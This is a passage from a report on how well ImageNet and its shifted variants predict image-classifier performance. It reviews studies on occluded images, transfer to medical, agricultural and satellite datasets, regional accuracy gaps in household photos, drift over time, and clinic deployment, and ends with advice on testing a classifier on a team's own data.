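| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Average | 19.9 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

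GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. Li and colleagues call the overall result a paradigm shift because people used to outperform models, and the best models now match or outperform people.

The result holds best for the checkerboard, where nothing is hidden and the model leads by more than 30 points. On Stickers and Geometric Shapes, at least 60% of the object is covered even at the lowest severity, and more than 90% at the highest. A network can then do well by recognizing the background that usually surrounds a fish or a bird in ImageNet. Li and colleagues accept that the models very probably use background pixels. The pictures come from ImageNet, and EVA-G had trained on ImageNet images, so it could have learned those backgrounds in a way the students could not. A high score on these images therefore doesn't show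 that it recognizes hidden objects better than people do.

A training method can resemble a distortion even when the training images don't. EVA networks learn partly by filling in masked parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason they do well on covered objects. Results for BEiT-v2, which is also trained by masking, only partly support this explanation. Its large version scored 43.8% on Stickers, about twice the score of a CLIP network of similar size, but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, where the CLIP network scored 55.4%.

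The models also fail on different pictures from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If a person is right half the time and a model 70% of the time, p_e is 50%. If they agree on 65% of the pictures, κ is 0.3. A κ of 1 would mean that they made errors on exactly the same pictures. The measured values were all below about 0.45. According to Li and colleagues, this matches the range found for older models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). Accuracy has since risen a great deal, but the models' mistakes have apparently not become more like people's.

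### Which test sets still have room?

Huang and colleagues tested 23 ways of adapting CLIP to unlabelled test images, all on ViT-B/16. The best result on each set gives an idea of how much room for improvement remains for a network of this size.

| Test set | CLIP without adaptation (%) | Best adapted result (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 66.7 | 71.1 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 3.2 |
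| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 52.1 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 58.4 | 10.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 25.5 | 30.9 | 5.4 |

ViT-B/16 scores well below the ceiling on all of these sets, but it is a small network from 2021, so its scores are a poor guide to how much the strongest encoders of 2026 can still improve. ImageNet-A separates the methods most clearly. ImageNetV2 adds little, since its scores mostly follow those on ImageNet.

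For larger networks, the standard ImageNet validation set is the test closest to saturation. EVA02-L, a relative of EVA-G, scores 90.1% on it. If about 12% of the original labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues found, a classifier that gave only valid answers could score no more than about 88%, so EVA02-L must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. Small differences at this level no longer show which model recognizes images better. They also make effective robustness less reliable, because its baseline depends on ImageNet accuracy. ImageNetV2 probably has a similar limit.

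Specialized photographs remain difficult for a model trained only on web images and captions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues cite zero-shot scores for CLIP ViT-B/32 of 7.5% on iWildCam's wildlife pictures and 13.0% on FMoW's satellite images. The class names may be part of the problem. People posting pictures on the web rarely name the exact species of antelope or caption an empty clearing "empty".

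## Do benchmark results predict performance in use?

Classifiers that score higher on ImageNet usually also do better on other photographs from the web, but ImageNet scores predict performance much less reliably on images collected to solve a practical problem. Neither ImageNet nor its shifted variants give a usable estimate of a classifier's accuracy on such images.

### Six datasets collected for a purpose

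CLIP's low zero-shot scores on wildlife and satellite pictures don't show whether a better network would help after training on the task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* with 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose ImageNet accuracies ranged from 56.5% to 83.4%. They fine-tuned every network on six datasets and searched extensively for good settings each time. Because the networks trained on the new task, the study tested transfer rather than accuracy under an unseen shift.

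Specialists assembled each of the six datasets for a particular use, and none comes from a web search. Four come from Kaggle competitions. The table shows how scores on each dataset changed with ImageNet accuracy among networks above 70%. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point on ImageNet goes with an extra point on that dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
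| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify 15 kinds of animal | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify 28 proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Tell healthy leaves from four diseases | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

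The slope for cassava leaves is 0.02, so a rise of 13 points on ImageNet goes with a gain of about 0.3 points on that dataset. Fang and colleagues conclude that network designs newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no progress on four of the six datasets. With at most 19 networks in each fit, none of the correlations is statistically significant by itself, so the larger slopes for camera traps and proteins could also be due to chance.

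A flat line can also mean that the task is too easy to separate the networks. That is probably true of EuroSAT, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5%. It isn't true of the eye disease dataset, where scores measure agreement with clinicians' grades and have a maximum of 1. Larger images, more augmentation and extra training data raised scores there by at least 0.03. With these changes, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, and ResNet-152, which is deeper and more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890. A single network in the best competition entry scored 0.927, so there was still room for improvement.

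Methods that help on ImageNet can also fail to transfer. Fang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 separately with the augmentation methods AugMix and RandAugment, then fine-tuned each model on the camera-trap and eye disease images. Both methods raised ImageNet accuracy, but only RandAugment improved results on the new tasks.

Kornblith and others had found that better ImageNet networks also did consistently better on 12 other datasets, all taken from the web. Fang and colleagues repeated one of those tests, on CIFAR-10, and found the same strong correlation, so their procedure is unlikely to have caused the flat lines in their other results. They suspect that the source of the images matters. A large enough set of web training images will include pictures similar to those in most web test sets, but it may not include any images of retinas.

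*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compares 500 randomly generated network designs across several datasets. Designs with lower error on ImageNet also tended to do better on the Insects dataset, but they tended to do worse on Powerline. This shows that a reversal is possible, but it doesn't show that a developer choosing between well-known networks should expect one, because random designs vary in ways that published ones don't.

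### Household photographs from around the world

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, tested 98 models on two collections of photographs that people took of things in and around their homes. Dollar Street has about 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six world regions. For each collection, they fitted a line to the models' results to find how much accuracy on it rose for each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet.

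| Test set | Points gained per point on ImageNet | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |

Accuracy on the standard shift benchmarks rose more than twice as fast as it did on Dollar Street. The comparison with the two sets of drawings is the least fair, because the newest models had been trained on drawings from the web. But the difference is similar for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

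The way the researchers scored Dollar Street may also flatten its line. A model trained on ImageNet can only answer with ImageNet's class names, so Dollar Street's labels had to be matched to them. The matches appear in an earlier version of the paper, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, and some are loose: "toys" became "toyshop", "light sources" became "table lamp" and "roof" became "tile roof". A network that correctly recognizes a thatched roof gets no credit, so better networks can't gain points on such pictures. These scoring errors may be more common in some regions than in others.

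Richards and colleagues compared accuracy in Europe, where models did best, with accuracy in Africa, where they did worst. On Dollar Street, the gap grew from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. When the researchers gave CLIP models the original Dollar Street names, the best one still had a gap of 17.0 points, so loose class matches can't explain the whole gap.

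The claim that disparities "more than tripled" depends on which models the comparison starts from, because a model with low accuracy in every region can have only a small gap between regions. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points, only 2.5 more than the ResNet average of 14.5. On GeoDE the gaps were much smaller, at 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and progress on the standard benchmarks did not predict whether they would shrink or grow. The safer conclusion is that years of progress on ImageNet and its variants did not close the gap between regions.

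Of five robustness interventions tested on ResNet-50, only AugMix narrowed the accuracy gap between regions on both Dollar Street and GeoDE, by 0.9 and 1.9 points. Training on more representative images helped more. Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet vision transformer on Dollar Street images. Its accuracy on new Dollar Street images rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, although much of this gain probably came from learning the dataset's own class names. The GeoDE results are more convincing because the network had not been trained on that dataset. Accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap between regions fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

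### Accuracy in later years

A team that tests a classifier on its own pictures can still overestimate its future accuracy if all the pictures come from the same years. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a benchmark of five datasets in which models train on the past and are tested on the future. Two of the datasets consist of images:

- Yearbook has 33,431 portraits from American high school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013, and the task is to predict the student's recorded gender. Training uses photographs from before 1970.
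- FMoW-Time rearranges the satellite images that WILDS also uses. Training covers 2002 to 2015, and the test covers 2016 and 2017.

On Yearbook, ordinary training (ERM) gave 98.0% accuracy on held-out portraits from the training years and 79.5% on later ones, with a low of 63.1% in the worst later period. Models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, so accuracy did not fall steadily with time. Fashions can come back, so the number of years since training is only a rough guide to the size of the shift.

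On the satellite images, accuracy fell 4 points, from 58.1% to 54.1%. The drop over time in WILDS was larger, at 6.7 points, possibly because the WILDS training images stop in 2013. The two benchmarks also split the images differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

None of the 12 alternatives to empirical risk minimization (ERM) was consistently better. The highest score on Yearbook was 84.3%, from a method that averages a network's weights from several points in training. But ERM's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so a lead of less than 5 points is weak evidence that a method is better. On the satellite images, no method beat ERM.

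Yao and colleagues report an average performance drop of 20% over all the Wild-Time tasks, but the scores in their main table imply a drop of about 11.5 percentage points. Neither figure shows how fast classifiers in general get worse over time, because Wild-Time, like WILDS, includes only datasets with a large drop.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Conditions in a clinic can affect a classifier in ways that no collection of labelled images covers. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease in eleven clinics in Thailand. After observing and interviewing nurses, they found that social and environmental factors in the clinics affected the program's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

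*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter to machine learning developers, concluded that the technology was not yet working well in production, despite research progress. Observation and interviews can show why a program runs into trouble, but they don't measure how much diagnostic accuracy was lost. The study is therefore good evidence that testing on stored photographs is not enough, but it doesn't show how often medical classifiers fail in use. In *Adding a human perspective to AI*, an article in the trade magazine NZ Optics, Beede recommends evaluating such systems in clinics, with clinicians and patients, before wide deployment.

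### Predicting the order and predicting the accuracy

The strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks concerns how they rank models. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. They chose classes unrelated to ImageNet's, such as "cleats" and "batter". A language model, rather than people, labelled the images by picking those from the web whose captions were close to the dictionary definition of each class, which lets in far more wrong labels.

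Nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to vision transformers, ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet when trained from scratch on ImageNot with equal tuning budgets. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. ImageNet scores alone would have correctly predicted the best network but overestimated its accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

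The nine designs were landmarks in the field, and most differ clearly in quality, so their order is easier to preserve than that of models with nearly equal scores. Several neighbouring models in Recht and colleagues' rankings swapped places even between the original ImageNet test set and an easier version of ImageNetV2.

ImageNot also doesn't contradict the flat lines for leaf disease and eye disease, because its pictures come from the web, as ImageNet's do, and it has a million of them for training. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result beyond ranking models to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring a model's capabilities.

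A simple calculation shows when the order carries over. Suppose a line with slope b predicts scores on the new task from ImageNet accuracy, and individual models scatter around it with standard deviation s. If one model is Δ points better on ImageNet, the chance that it is also better on the new task is

Φ( bΔ / (s√2) )

with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. Take a lead of 5 points and a scatter of 1 point. With ImageNetV2's slope of 1.18, the better ImageNet model is almost certain to win. With the cassava slope of 0.02, its chance is 53%, barely better than a coin toss.

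ImageNet scores predict fairly well which models will do better on Dollar Street (R² = 0.93), but they can't predict how accurate a model will be there unless other models have already been tested on it. For example, the vision transformer that Richards and colleagues retrained had scored only 23.5% before retraining, which its ImageNet score alone could not have predicted.

### What a team should measure on its own data

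The most useful test uses a sample of labelled pictures from the place where the classifier will work, taken with the same cameras and by the same people. The sample doesn't have to be large. With 400 pictures and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points. Comparing two models on the same pictures is more precise than comparing scores from separate samples. If 10% of the pictures are classified correctly by only one of the two models, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 2 points with 1,000 pictures.

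The test images should be newer than the training images. If the classifier will have to work at new sites, the test images should also come from sites that supplied no training images. Accuracy for each site, class and group matters as well as the average. Images too poor to classify should stay in the sample, because staff will have to deal with them too. Since conditions change, the team should repeat the test with new images after deployment.

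The team also has to choose its metric before comparing models. On the melanoma images, Fang and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy matched their ImageNet ranking more closely than ranking them by the competition's own metric did. Melanomas appear in 8.8% of those images, so a model that never reports one would be 91.2% accurate.

Public benchmarks can still help a team draw up a shortlist by ruling out clearly weak models, and a poor result on blur or unusual viewpoints suggests what to look for in the team's own pictures. Scores on other practical tasks may help more than another ImageNet variant. For five of their six datasets, Fang and colleagues predicted a network's score better from its ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the other five datasets than from ImageNet accuracy alone. The shortlist should include an older network such as ResNet-50, which may do just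 as well after fine-tuning and leave more of the budget for collecting pictures.
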